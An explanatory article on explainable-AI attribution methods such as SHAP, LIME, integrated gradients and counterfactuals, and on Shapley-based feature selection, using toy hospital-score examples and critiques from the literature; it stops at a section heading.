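# Explainable AI for feature selection and compliance auditing in safety-relevant models

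## How explanation methods work and what they are used for

Explainable AI is a field of machine learning that studies why models produce their outputs. Its best-known methods start from a trained model and report which inputs an output depended on and how much. Developers use these reports to choose a model's inputs, and auditors use them to check whether a model depends on something it should not.

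A hospital might score every emergency patient for the risk of needing intensive care within two days. The score comes from a model, a function that takes numbers about the patient, such as age, blood pressure, blood test results, earlier admissions and postcode, and returns one number between 0 and 1. Each input is called a feature. The team building the model wants to know which features it should use, since every extra blood test takes time and money and some add nothing. Feature selection means choosing which features a model may use, before or while it is built. Later, someone who did not build the model may want to know whether it relies on a feature it should not, such as the patient's race or insurer. A compliance audit is a check, by someone other than the builder, that a model meets a stated rule.

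The hospital score is a safety-relevant model, meaning one whose errors can injure people or wrongly deny them something important. If the score is too low, a patient who is getting worse goes to an ordinary ward. A mortgage model also counts, because its errors can deny a family a house.

A model can rely on the wrong information in several ways. The simplest is direct use of a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race or sex on which the law forbids certain decisions to depend. Deleting that column from the data is not enough, because a permitted feature such as postcode may be a proxy, meaning that it carries information about the protected attribute. A model can also learn a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but has no real connection to the task. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) cites a medical example in which patient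 ID numbers correlated heavily with the answer in both the training and test data. A model that uses the ID number can pass its developers' accuracy tests and then fail on new patients. This fault would be hard to detect from the predictions alone, but a list of the features behind each prediction would show "patient ID" near the top.

Some models need no separate explanation. For example, anyone can follow the branches of a short decision tree and see what it does. Models too complicated to read are usually explained post hoc, meaning that the explanation is computed after the model is finished. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper on financial supervision, classifies SHAP, LIME and counterfactual explanations as post hoc. A post hoc explanation is simpler than the model it describes, so it can misrepresent the model.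 Fidelity is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does.

### A toy score

A version of the hospital score with two features is enough to show how the methods work. Let *a* be 1 if the patient's blood pressure is low and 0 if it is normal, and let *b* be 1 if the patient is over 75 and 0 otherwise. The score is

$$0.1 + 0.4a + 0.2b + 0.2ab$$

| Patient | *a* | *b* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
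| Younger, normal blood pressure | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Younger, low blood pressure | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Over 75, normal blood pressure | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Over 75, low blood pressure | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |

A feature attribution gives each feature a score for how much it contributed to a prediction. For example, a model predicts 0.9 for an 80-year-old with low blood pressure, which is 0.8 more than for a younger patient without low blood pressure. Low blood pressure alone adds 0.4 and age alone adds 0.2. The remaining 0.2 appears only when both are present, and an attribution method has to allocate it between the two features.

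### LIME

LIME, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, fits a simple linear model to the original model's answers near one input. The procedure begins by cutting the input into parts that a person can recognise: words in a text, patches of similar pixels in an image, features in a patient record. LIME then makes many altered copies of the input, each with a random selection of parts switched off, and runs the original model on every copy. Copies that resemble the original input get a large weight and distant copies a small one. The last step finds the linear model *g* that minimises

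$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z)\bigr)^2$$

where *f(z)* is the original model's output on a copy, *g(z)* is the linear model's output and *π(z)* is the weight. A cap on the number of parts keeps the result short enough to read. The coefficients of *g* are the explanation.

The 80-year-old's record has only four possible copies. If the unaltered record has a weight of 1, each copy with one feature switched off has 1/2, and the copy with both off has 1/4, the best-fitting linear model has a coefficient of 0.533 for blood pressure and 0.333 for age. These add up to nearly 0.87, more than the 0.8 to be explained. Different weights would give different coefficients.

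Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge two limits of LIME. If the original model is highly nonlinear even close to the input, a linear model cannot approximate it well there, though LIME can measure how poor the fit is. The explanation also depends on how the input is divided into parts. For example, a model that labels sepia photographs "retro" responds to the colour of the whole image, so a list of image patches cannot explain its prediction.

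### The Shapley value and SHAP

SHAP deals with the leftover by a rule from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley took up the question of how the members of a team should split what they earn together, when some combinations of members earn more than others. Shapley's solution imagines the members arriving one at a time and credits each with the rise in earnings at the moment of arrival. A member's average credit over all possible orders of arrival is the Shapley value. For a team *N* of *n* members it is

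$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here *v(S)* is the value of a group *S* that does not include member *i*, and the bracketed term is the value *i* adds by joining. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*.

In an explanation of a prediction, the features are the members and the model's output is the earnings. The toy score has two features, which can be added in two orders. If blood pressure is added first, it raises the score by 0.4, from 0.1 to 0.5, and age then raises it by another 0.4. If age is added first, it raises the score by 0.2, and blood pressure then raises it by 0.6. Averaged over the two orders, blood pressure contributes 0.5 and age contributes 0.3, which sum to the total rise of 0.8.

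A team of three can assemble in six orders. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the whole team earns 25 and one player earns 7 alone. That player adds 7 in four of the orders and 2 in the two orders where both teammates have already arrived. The player's average contribution is 32/6, or about 5.3.

Why average over orders, and not use some other rule? Shapley proved that only this rule has all four of the following properties, which the literature calls axioms:

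- Efficiency: the shares add up to the team's whole earnings.
- Symmetry: two members who add the same amount to every group get the same share.
- Dummy, or null player: a member who never adds anything gets nothing.
- Linearity: if the earnings of two games are added together, so are the shares.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) sets out the core of the proof. Any pattern of earnings is a sum of simple games, in each of which one fixed group earns a fixed amount if all its members are present and nothing otherwise. In each game, the dummy axiom gives players outside the group zero, while symmetry and efficiency split the amount equally among its members. By linearity, a player's total share is the sum of its shares in these games. The toy score is already such a sum, with 0.4 belonging to blood pressure, 0.2 to age, and 0.2 to the pair. Splitting the pair's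 0.2 equally gives blood pressure 0.5 and age 0.3.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) brought several existing explanation methods under this theory and named the result SHAP, now a family of methods that estimate Shapley values for a model's predictions. The paper restated the requirements for explanations as three properties. Local accuracy requires the attributions to add up to the model's output, and missingness requires a feature absent from the input to get zero. Consistency requires that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever other features are present, its attribution does not fall. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's weights, which come from rules of thumb, can break local accuracy or consistency, as they did for the 80-year-old.

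Their remedy keeps LIME's regression and changes the weights. KernelSHAP gives a copy with *k* of the *M* features present the weight

$$\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{k}\,k\,(M-k)}$$

This weight is infinite when no features or all features are present, so the line must pass exactly through those two points. In the toy case, its coefficients are 0.5 and 0.3, which are the Shapley values.

The main practical obstacle is the amount of computation required. Twenty features form more than a million groups, and Sarpong and Commey treat exact calculation as generally infeasible for more than twenty features. KernelSHAP therefore uses only a sample of the groups. For models made of decision trees, a variant called TreeSHAP calculates exact values quickly by working through the branches. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by British regulators in which SHAP and feature importance scores were the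 explanation methods that financial firms used most.

The same formula can be used for feature selection if *v(S)* is the accuracy of a model trained on the features in *S*. Rozemberczki and colleagues call this the feature selection game. Features that raise accuracy in many combinations then rank high, but the ranking can still mislead someone choosing a set of features. The axioms guarantee a fair division of whatever *v* measures, but not that *v* measures the right thing.

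### Integrated gradients

A neural network for chest X-rays may have tens of thousands of pixels as features, far too many for averaging over orders. But a network has a gradient, which gives the rate at which the output changes when each input changes slightly. Software can compute all these rates in a single backward pass.

The gradient alone makes a poor attribution because it describes only how the model behaves near the input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, so *x* would get no credit, although it is the only reason the output is 1.

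Integrated gradients, their solution, adds up the gradient along the way. The user picks a baseline, a neutral input such as a black image, and the method moves in a straight line from the baseline *x'* to the actual input *x*:

$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + t(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

In practice, 20 to 300 gradient calculations approximate the integral. The attributions sum to the model's output at the input minus its output at the baseline, a property Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. In the toy score, the slope for blood pressure is 0.4 + 0.2*b* and the slope for age is 0.2 + 0.2*a*. Along the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the two slopes average 0.5 and 0.3.

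That result matches the Shapley values, but the two methods can disagree. One example is a model that outputs the smaller of its two inputs, with a baseline of 0 for both and input values of 1 and 3. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input with value 1, because it is the smaller one all along the path from the baseline, while Shapley averaging gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one method over the other is somewhat subjective.

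The baseline matters at least as much. If the 80-year-old is compared with a younger patient who also has low blood pressure, the rise to explain is 0.4, and all of it is attributed to age and none to blood pressure. Sarpong and Commey make the same point with a product of two numbers, where both attributions are correct but for different comparisons. The mathematical case for the straight line also had to be corrected after other researchers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) supplied four sets of axioms that do single out the method within a class of attribution methods.

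### Counterfactual explanations

A rejected loan applicant may have little use for a list of feature contributions. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed counterfactual explanations, which give the smallest change to an input that would have changed the model's decision. For example, the applicant could be told that they earned £30,000 and would have received the loan with an income of £45,000.

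Finding one is a search. The algorithm looks for an altered input *x'* that makes the following quantity small:

$$\lambda\,\bigl(f(x') - y'\bigr)^2 + d(x, x')$$

The target output is *y'*, and *d* measures the distance between the altered input and the real one. Gradually raising *λ* forces the output toward the target, while the distance term keeps the change small. For *d*, Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each feature by how widely that feature typically varies, then adding up the results. This scaling keeps a one-year change in age from counting the same as a one-pound change in income. The distance measure also tends to produce answers that people can follow because they change only one or two features.

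Suppose the hospital sends patients who score above 0.6 to intensive care. The 80-year-old scored 0.9. With normal blood pressure, the score would have been 0.3, and with an age under 75, it would have been 0.5. Either change reverses the decision, and the two are equally small if each counts as one step. There may therefore be more than one closest counterfactual, and Wachter and colleagues recommend offering several.

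If the smallest change that reverses a decision includes a change of race, then the decision depended on race. But a counterfactual that does not change a protected attribute is not evidence that the attribute was irrelevant. For example, an auditor who received only the blood pressure counterfactual for the 80-year-old would see no mention of age, even though age contributed 0.3.

### What replaces a removed feature

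In the toy score, setting a feature to 0 switched it off, because 0 stood for a normal value. Real models have no such setting, and most cannot run with a missing input, so something has to fill the gap. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows that 26 explanation methods, including SHAP and LIME, can each be described by three choices: how to remove features, which behaviour of the model to measure, and how to summarise the measurements into a result for each feature. The ways of removing a feature it lists include replacing it with zeros, grey pixels, blurring or samples from a generative model, and training a new model without it. For data such as hospital records, the dispute is mostly about two ways of removing a feature.

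Interventional removal replaces the removed features' values with values from other patients, independently of the features that remain. *v(S)* is then the average of *f* when the features in *S* keep this patient's values and the rest come from the population. For a linear model, a feature's attribution is its coefficient times the difference between the patient's value and the feature's average.

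Values drawn independently may be incompatible. Say the hospital score uses height, weight and body mass index, which is weight divided by height squared. Removing the index this way can produce an impossible patient who is 1.80 metres tall, weighs 70 kilograms and has an index of 41 taken from someone else. The training data contained nothing similar, so the model's output depends on how it happens to extrapolate, yet that output still goes into the explanation. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) object to interventional methods on this ground in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. A dishonest developer can also exploit the weakness to hide a feature.

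Conditional removal replaces a removed feature only with values that are consistent with the remaining features. If body mass index is removed for a patient who is 1.80 metres tall and weighs 70 kilograms, the replacement value is about 22. *v(S)* is then the model's average output over patients who share this patient's values for the features in *S*. The inputs stay realistic, but a feature can receive credit for the information it carries about other features.

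*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives a minimal example in which conditional removal credits a feature that the model ignores. The model's output equals *x₁*, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A second feature, *x₂*, always has the same value as *x₁*, but the model doesn't use it. Suppose both are 1. The expected output is 1/2 when neither feature is known and 1 once *x₂* is known, because *x₂* reveals *x₁*. So *x₂* contributes 1/2 if it is added first and nothing if it is added second. Its Shapley value is the average, 1/4, the same as that of *x₁*. Under interventional removal, *x₂* gets zero. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) describes a medical counterpart, a model of mortality risk that leaves out body mass index. Conditional removal still credits the index because it correlates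 with features that the model does use.

Suppose *x₁* is postcode and *x₂* is race, in a town where the two coincide. An auditor who uses interventional removal finds that race has no effect. This is true of how the model computes its output, but it may miss what the audit is meant to detect. With conditional removal, the auditor finds that race matters, though the developer can truthfully reply that the model does not take race as an input. Interventional removal is the better test if the rule only forbids race as an input. If the rule also covers proxies, conditional removal can help reveal them, although Chen and colleagues note that a plain analysis of correlations can too.

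Researchers disagree about which method should be the default. Janzing and colleagues argue for interventional removal, because the question is what happens to the output when someone changes an input. Covert and colleagues argue that only conditional removal is consistent with the standard axioms of probability. Kumar and colleagues call the choice a catch-22. They point out that conditional removal requires a statistical model of how all the features relate to each other, so the explanation depends on a second model. It also depends on which features the auditor chooses to include.

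Suppose the patient record in the toy score holds age twice, as "over 75" and as a date of birth, and that learning either one reveals the other. The three features can be added in six orders. Blood pressure comes first in two of them and adds 0.4. In the other four, some version of age is already known, and blood pressure adds 0.6. Its average rises from 0.5 to 0.53. Each version of age gets 0.13, and together they get 0.27, compared with 0.3 when age was listed once, although the predictions haven't changed. Two fairness audits of the same model could differ in this way if only one counted a redundant column.

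Chen and colleagues argue that the right choice between conditional and interventional removal depends on the purpose, which seems the most useful position for audits. To apply it, the auditor must know which kind of removal the software uses. Knowing that an analysis used SHAP is not enough, because implementations differ. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values by conditional removal, but KernelSHAP estimates them as if the features were independent, which amounts to interventional removal. TreeSHAP offers both kinds.

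### The model, the world and the single patient

An attribution of 0.5 to low blood pressure means that a different number in that field would have lowered the model's score. Whether raising the patient's blood pressure would keep the patient out of intensive care is a medical question, and the model may not help answer it. Janzing and colleagues distinguish the number entered into the model from the real property of the patient. The entered number causes the output regardless of what causes what in the patient's body.

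People sometimes use a model's explanations to learn about the world. For example, a biologist who trains a model to find genes that affect a drug's success has little interest in which of several correlated genes the model used. Chen and colleagues recommend conditional removal for this purpose because it spreads credit over all the informative genes. A bank customer who was refused a loan, however, needs to know which information the bank's model used.

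LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and counterfactuals give local explanations, which explain one prediction at a time. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour across the whole population, and is often made by averaging the size of each feature's SHAP values over many patients. A feature that decides the outcome for only one patient in a thousand will have an average near zero. Ribeiro and colleagues also warn that an explanation faithful near one input may not be faithful elsewhere. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues observe that customers mostly need local explanations, while developers, validators and regulators need global ones. Wachter and colleagues expect large-scale statistics to uncover systematic bias better than explanations of individual decisions do.

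### Parties, access and the rule

An audit involves at least a builder, an auditor and the people whom the model's decisions affect. Often the user is a separate party, such as a hospital that bought the model from a software company. The auditor may be an internal audit office, an independent validator, a regulator or an outside researcher. Purchased models are especially hard to audit because sellers may refuse to disclose how they work. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues compare how financial authorities respond to this problem. American guidance lets banks test how the outputs change with the inputs if the seller won't disclose this information. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates is stricter and requires firms to treat a purchased model that they do not fully understand as unfit for purpose.

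An auditor's options depend on what they can access. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs to the model and record its outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the model's internals, including its parameters and gradients. Access to training data and documentation is separate from access to the model, and an auditor may have either without the other. Auditors are most limited when they see only the explanations or answers that the company chooses to provide.

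| Method | Result | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Coefficients of a local linear model | Queries |
| KernelSHAP | Estimated Shapley values | Queries and a sample of typical inputs |
| TreeSHAP | Shapley values for tree models | The trees themselves |
| Integrated gradients | Attributions relative to a baseline | Gradients |
| Counterfactual search | A nearby input with a different decision | Queries; gradients make the search faster |

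An audit also needs a rule precise enough to test. "The score must not discriminate" could mean that race is not among the inputs, which the auditor can check from the input list without an explanation method. It could also mean that changing only race never changes the score, which the auditor can test with pairs of inputs that differ only in race. A rule that the score must not use postcode as a proxy for race is harder to test, because postcode may also carry legitimate information, such as the distance to the nearest clinic. An attribution can show how much the score depends on postcode, but not how much of that dependence reflects race and how much reflects distance.

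## Choosing features by Shapley value

A hospital team with 60 candidate features and room for ten cannot try every combination, because there are about 75 billion sets of ten. The practical alternative is to rank the features and keep those at the top. With SHAP, the usual procedure has four steps:

1. Train a model on all the candidate features.
2. Compute every feature's SHAP value for many patients, ignore the minus signs, and average.
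3. Keep the *k* features with the largest averages.
4. Train a new model on those features alone and test it on patients it has not seen.

The average in step 2 is

$$\bar\phi_i = \mathbb{E}_x\,\bigl|\phi_i(x)\bigr|$$

where *φᵢ(x)* is the SHAP value of feature *i* for patient *x*. Without the absolute value, a feature that raises the score for half the patients and lowers it for the other half would average out to about zero. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) describes dropping features with small averages as typical practice. It counts a feature as safe to discard if the feature has no influence on the model's output for any input that the data can contain. That is a condition on the model already trained. The hospital team cares at least as much about step 4, the accuracy of the next model.

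### Effect on the output and effect on accuracy

A SHAP value measures how far a feature moves a prediction, whether or not the direction is right. Suppose that, by chance, patients in even-numbered beds did worse in the training data, and the model learned to add 0.1 to their scores and subtract 0.1 from everyone else's. Bed number then has a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.1. Another feature correctly moves scores up or down by 0.05, so its value is 0.05 and it ranks below bed number. Yet on new patients, deleting bed number lowers the mean squared error by 0.01, while deleting the other feature raises it by 0.0025.

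The alternative is to divide predictive accuracy among features, as Rozemberczki and colleagues do in the feature selection game. A method called SAGE does something similar for a finished model. It attributes the model's predictive performance, measured by a loss function, to features, whereas SHAP explains individual predictions (Shida, Shiraishi and colleagues, 2026, *Selective Inference for Shapley-Based Feature Selection in Nonlinear Regression Models*).

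Shapley-based selection is most likely to work when it ranks features by accuracy, because that is closer to what the team wants. Even then, it fails in some very simple cases.

### Three copies of one measurement

Suppose the hospital database stores the same blood test under three column names. We measure accuracy as explained variance, the share of the variation in outcomes that the predictions account for. Any one copy of the test explains 0.5, and all three together explain no more than that. Feature C adds 0.3 and feature D adds 0.2, whatever else is in the model.

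When features are added one at a time, only the first of the three copies contributes anything, and it contributes 0.5. Each copy comes first in a third of the orders, so its Shapley value is 0.5/3, or about 0.167.

| Feature | Shapley value | Loss of accuracy if it alone is left out |
|---|---|---|
| Each copy of the blood test | 0.167 | 0 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.2 |

A team that keeps the top two features keeps C and D, which together explain 0.5. C and one copy of the blood test would have explained 0.8. The team loses the blood test, the best single feature, because the database stores it three times.

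Ordinary SHAP averages can misrank features in the same way, depending on how the model was trained. Ridge regression, a linear method that penalises large coefficients, spreads its weight evenly over identical columns. If the features contribute independently and have distributions of the same shape, the average SHAP values are proportional to 0.24 for each copy, 0.55 for C and 0.45 for D. A model that used only one of the copies would give that copy 0.71, and the ranking would be correct.

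The last column of the table is a rival measure called LOCO, for "leave one covariate out" (a covariate is a feature). The analyst retrains the model without feature *j* and records how much the error grows:

$$\psi_j = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(Y-\mu_{-j}(X))^2\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[(Y-\mu(X))^2\bigr]$$

Here *Y* is the outcome, *μ* is the best prediction from all the features and *μ₋ⱼ* is the best prediction without feature *j*. LOCO gives each copy a value of zero because the other two remain. These values are correct, but a team that deleted every feature with a value of zero would delete all three copies and lose half the explained variance. Deleting one feature at a time and recomputing the values avoids this, because the third copy has a LOCO value of 0.5 once the other two are gone.

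The value of a copy depends on which other features the team keeps, which a fixed list of scores cannot represent. Covert and colleagues note that methods which select features return a best set rather than shares of credit. If two features are interchangeable, swapping one for the other leaves an equally good set. The example has three best pairs, each made up of C and a different copy.

### Credit for a feature that adds nothing

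A feature can also rank too high. Let X be an accurate measurement and Z a noisy reading of the same thing. X alone explains 0.6 of the variance, Z alone 0.2, and the two together 0.6. Z adds 0.2 if it enters the model first and nothing if it enters after X. Its Shapley value is the average, 0.1, even though Z is redundant once the model includes X.

This matters when a team can keep only some of the features. Suppose a third feature, W, adds 0.05 to any model. The Shapley ranking puts Z above W, so a team limited to two features keeps X and Z, which explain 0.6, when X and W would have explained 0.65. LOCO correctly ranks W above Z, with scores of 0.05 and 0.

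Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, produced the same effect with a trained model. They simulated two features with a correlation of 0.6 and an outcome that depended on only one of them. With 10,000 samples, 100 repetitions and a gradient boosting model, which combines many small decision trees, SAGE still gave importance to the irrelevant feature. More data would not remove this effect, because in theory the irrelevant feature alone can explain 36% (0.6²) of what the relevant one explains, and its Shapley value is half of that.

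### Verdinelli and Wasserman's critique

Some researchers had recommended Shapley values as a remedy for correlated features, because LOCO gives zero importance to both features in an identical pair, while Shapley gives them equal positive shares. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, dispute that this solves the problem. If *d* features are identical, each gets 1/*d* of the credit, so with enough copies a reader could conclude that none of them matters. They also give a version of the Z example in which Shapley credits a feature that has no functional relationship with the outcome.

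They show that, when the value of a set is its prediction error, a Shapley value is a weighted average of LOCO values over every smaller model that the features could form. Their main objection to using the Shapley axioms here is that most of the smaller models predict badly and nobody would use them, so it is unclear why a feature's performance in them should count. They also question whether importance should have to add up to a total when features interact. A LOCO value is the increase in error from dropping a feature, but they see no comparably plain meaning in a Shapley value of 7.2. Computing Shapley values accurately can also require refitting the model thousands of times.

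Verdinelli and Wasserman recommend a modified LOCO, which divides the original by the part of the feature's variance that the other features cannot predict. In a linear model, this recovers the square of the feature's coefficient. If the feature has an exact copy, however, the numerator and denominator are both zero, so the measure is undefined. They also study a measure that removes correlation altogether by calculating LOCO as if the feature were independent of the others. They call this correction a "Faustian bargain" because it needs predictions for combinations of values that rarely occur in the data. In one of their simulations, where one feature was close to three times the square of another, the corrected measure was much too small.

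For correlated features, they suggest measuring LOCO for groups. The analyst starts with one feature, adds the feature most correlated with it, recomputes LOCO for the pair, and continues. In the blood test example, LOCO would stay at zero for one copy and for two, then jump to 0.5 when the group contained all three, so the team would know to keep one of them.

### Huang and Marques-Silva's critique

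Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) criticize Shapley values on logical grounds in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*. They call a set of features sufficient for a prediction if fixing those features at their current values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature would make it insufficient. A feature that belongs to no minimal sufficient set is irrelevant to the prediction.

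Huang and Marques-Silva give an example with four yes-or-no inputs, where the output is 1 if the fourth input is 1 and exactly two of the first three are 1. When all four inputs are 1, the output is 0. Fixing the first three inputs guarantees this output, and no smaller set does, so the fourth input is irrelevant. Yet its Shapley value is 0.17, the largest of the four, while each of the others gets −0.12. They prove that such functions exist for any number of inputs from four upward, and argue that misleading rankings of this kind are unacceptable in high-risk uses.

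A sequel, *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023), extends the argument beyond yes-or-no outputs. Its simplest example sorts inputs into classes numbered 0 to 3 and assigns class 1 exactly when the first of three features is 1. For an input in class 1, the Shapley values are −0.04 for the first feature, −0.17 for the second and −0.29 for the third, so the only feature that matters ranks last by absolute value. The example is weaker than it looks because the calculation averages the class numbers as if class 3 were three times class 1. If the analyst instead explains whether the input is in class 1, the first feature gets 0.5 and the others get zero.

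The four-input example does not have that weakness, but its Shapley value does reflect a real effect of the fourth input. The average output is 3/16 over all possible inputs and 3/8 over those whose fourth value is 1. Fixing the fourth input at 1 therefore doubles the average output, even though that input plays no part in guaranteeing this particular output of 0.

Huang and Marques-Silva also use "feature selection" in a special sense, to mean choosing the features that suffice to explain one prediction. This differs from a hospital team's task of choosing inputs for a model. In the four-input example, the model outputs 0 whenever the fourth input is 0, so deleting that input as "irrelevant" would damage the model. Their result is a warning about explaining single decisions and offers little guidance on which inputs to keep. They also prove that the smallest changes that reverse a single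 prediction never include an irrelevant feature.

### Why the standard defence does not save the ranking

Defenders of Shapley values can reply that attribution and selection have different purposes. Zheng and Raskutti (2026) explain in *MinShap* that attribution measures how much a feature contributes, while selection determines whether the feature is redundant once all the others are available. On this view, 0.167 is a fair share for each copy of the blood test, and Z gets credit, as expected, for the information it carries.

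The reply works as a defence of attribution. Reyero Lobo and colleagues make a related point about house prices, where the number of rooms and the floor area overlap. Whether an importance score should shrink because of this overlap depends on what its user wants to know. But the four-step procedure selects features by their attributions. If attribution and selection are different questions, answering the first does not answer the second, and the reply amounts to an argument against step 3.

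The ranking finds the best set when each feature contributes the same amount whichever other features are in the model. A feature's Shapley value then equals that amount, so the *k* features with the largest values are the best *k*. Real hospital data are rarely like this, because blood tests, diagnoses and age carry overlapping information.

Step 4 offers some protection, because a team that retrained on C and D would see explained variance fall from 1.0 to 0.5 and know that something had gone wrong. The test would not show that a better pair existed. If the team allowed three features, it would keep C, D and one copy and lose no explained variance. So a SHAP ranking can serve as a rough first filter when the team can keep more features than it needs, provided that it removes duplicates first and compares the result with other sets. The ranking does not show that the discarded features were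 unimportant.

### MinShap: the minimum in place of the average

Zheng and Raskutti's MinShap also adds features in different orders, but it scores each feature by its smallest contribution instead of averaging the contributions as a Shapley value does. Z's contributions are 0.2 and 0, so its score is 0 and MinShap drops it. X's contributions are 0.6 and 0.4, so MinShap keeps it with a score of 0.4.

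Their example is a chain in which X₁ influences X₂, X₂ influences X₃, and X₃ influences the outcome, with random noise entering at each step. Once X₃ is known, X₁ and X₂ add no information about the outcome. The Shapley values of X₁, X₂ and X₃ are nevertheless 0.33, 0.83 and 1.83, while their minimum contributions are 0, 0 and 1.

The method assumes null monotonicity, which means that a feature that adds nothing to some set of features also adds nothing to any larger set. Under this condition, Zheng and Raskutti prove that a feature's minimum contribution is zero exactly when the feature adds nothing to all the others combined. The condition fails if, for example, an outcome is 1 when two coin flips differ and 0 otherwise. Neither coin alone predicts the outcome, so both have a minimum of zero and MinShap drops them, although together they determine the outcome. Zheng and Raskutti exclude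 such cases by assuming that the data contain no accidental cancellations.

The theorem also means that MinShap does not solve the problem in the blood test example. Each of the three copies adds nothing once the other two are included, so each has a minimum of zero and MinShap drops them all. Reyero Lobo and colleagues assume that no feature is an exact function of the others, and advise filtering out repeated features or choosing one representative of each group beforehand.

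Although the minimum is zero exactly when LOCO is zero, LOCO is more vulnerable to noise. With limited data, a redundant feature may appear to help in LOCO's single comparison by luck. MinShap samples a number of random orders and keeps a feature only if its smallest contribution clears a threshold, so a redundant feature would have to appear useful in every sampled order.

Zheng and Raskutti compared MinShap with LOCO and GCM on four kinds of simulated data with 20 features and 3,000 samples, running each simulation 100 times. LOCO tended to keep features that had no effect. GCM, which checks whether a feature and the outcome are still correlated after accounting for the other features, tended to miss features that had an effect. MinShap was more accurate than either. Its selections were also more consistent between runs, with an average overlap of 0.78 to 0.98 on a scale where 1 means identical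 sets, compared with 0.67 to 0.74 for LOCO. When they repeated LOCO on random halves of the data and kept the features it chose most often, it nearly matched MinShap but took much longer. With small samples, LOCO and GCM did better than MinShap.

The results on real data are less favourable than the simulations. These are the figures for random forests, which average many decision trees:

| Dataset | MinShap | LOCO | GCM |
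|---|---|---|---|
| Wine quality (1,599 wines, 11 features) | 3 features, error 0.429 | 3 features, error 0.429 | 8 features, error 0.424 |
| California house prices (20,640 districts, 8 features) | 3 features, error 0.346 | 7 features, error 0.320 | 7 features, error 0.316 |
| Diabetes progression (442 patients, 10 features) | 2 features, error 3,708 | 2 features, error 3,438 | 6 features, error 3,294 |

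The error is the mean squared error on held-out data. MinShap's selections predicted slightly or clearly worse than those of both rivals on all three datasets, and the same was true with boosted trees. The wine differences are well within the margin of error, but the house price differences are not. MinShap therefore seems to produce short, stable lists but lose some accuracy. That might suit a researcher looking for the main causes of a disease. A hospital would have to decide whether skipping a few measurements was worth the extra errors. The diabetes data, with 442 patients, are the only medical test of the method here.

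### Selective inference: correcting for having looked

MinShap deals with redundancy. A different problem arises when a team ranks features, keeps the highest-ranked ones, and then tests their statistical significance on the same data. Among ten features that are all noise, some will score well by chance. The team picks those, so an ordinary test exaggerates the evidence for them.

Selective inference corrects the test by taking the choice into account. Shida and colleagues apply it to a Shapley score based on how much each feature reduces prediction error. They split the observed outcomes into a part that bears on the tested feature and a remainder. Then they hold the remainder fixed and vary only the size, *r*, of the part that bears on the feature. For every size they work out whether the procedure would still have chosen the same features and the same model settings. The sizes that pass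 form a set of intervals, *R*. The corrected p-value, the probability of an effect at least this large if the feature did nothing, is

$$p = \frac{\int_{R\,\cap\,[r_{\text{obs}},\infty)} f(r)\,dr}{\int_{R} f(r)\,dr}$$

where *r*ₒᵦₛ is the observed size and *f* is its ordinary distribution when the feature has no effect. The denominator makes the correction. It restricts the comparison to datasets that would have led the team to the same choice.

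Shida and colleagues generated datasets in which none of ten features had any effect, selected the top two, and tested one of them at the 5% level. A valid test should give a false positive in 5% of runs. The uncorrected test gave one in 14% to 26% of runs, depending on the setting, and the corrected test in 4.6% to 5.2%. They also tried a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the p-value by the number of choices the procedure could have made. It almost never gave a false positive, but it was so strict that it missed many real effects.

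They then drew small samples from eight public datasets, none of which involves decisions about people. The subjects include concrete strength, wine quality and building energy use. With 20 observations per sample, the selected feature was significant in 11% to 77% of samples under the corrected test, depending on the dataset, and in at most 8% under the Bonferroni version. Nobody knows for certain which features matter in these datasets, so the higher rates count as successes only if the selected features are relevant.

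The 5% error rate is guaranteed only when testing one feature at a time, in a particular kind of regression model, with normally distributed noise of known size. The calculation also goes through every subset of the features, so it is infeasible for the hospital's 60 candidate features.

Even where it applies, the corrected test would not remove Z. Its null hypothesis is that the feature does not reduce error, either alone or in any combination with the other selected features. Z alone explains 0.2 of the variance, so this hypothesis is false, and with enough data the test will reject it. Selective inference protects against features that were selected by chance, but a redundant feature may carry real information.

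### Why deleting a protected attribute leaves its proxies

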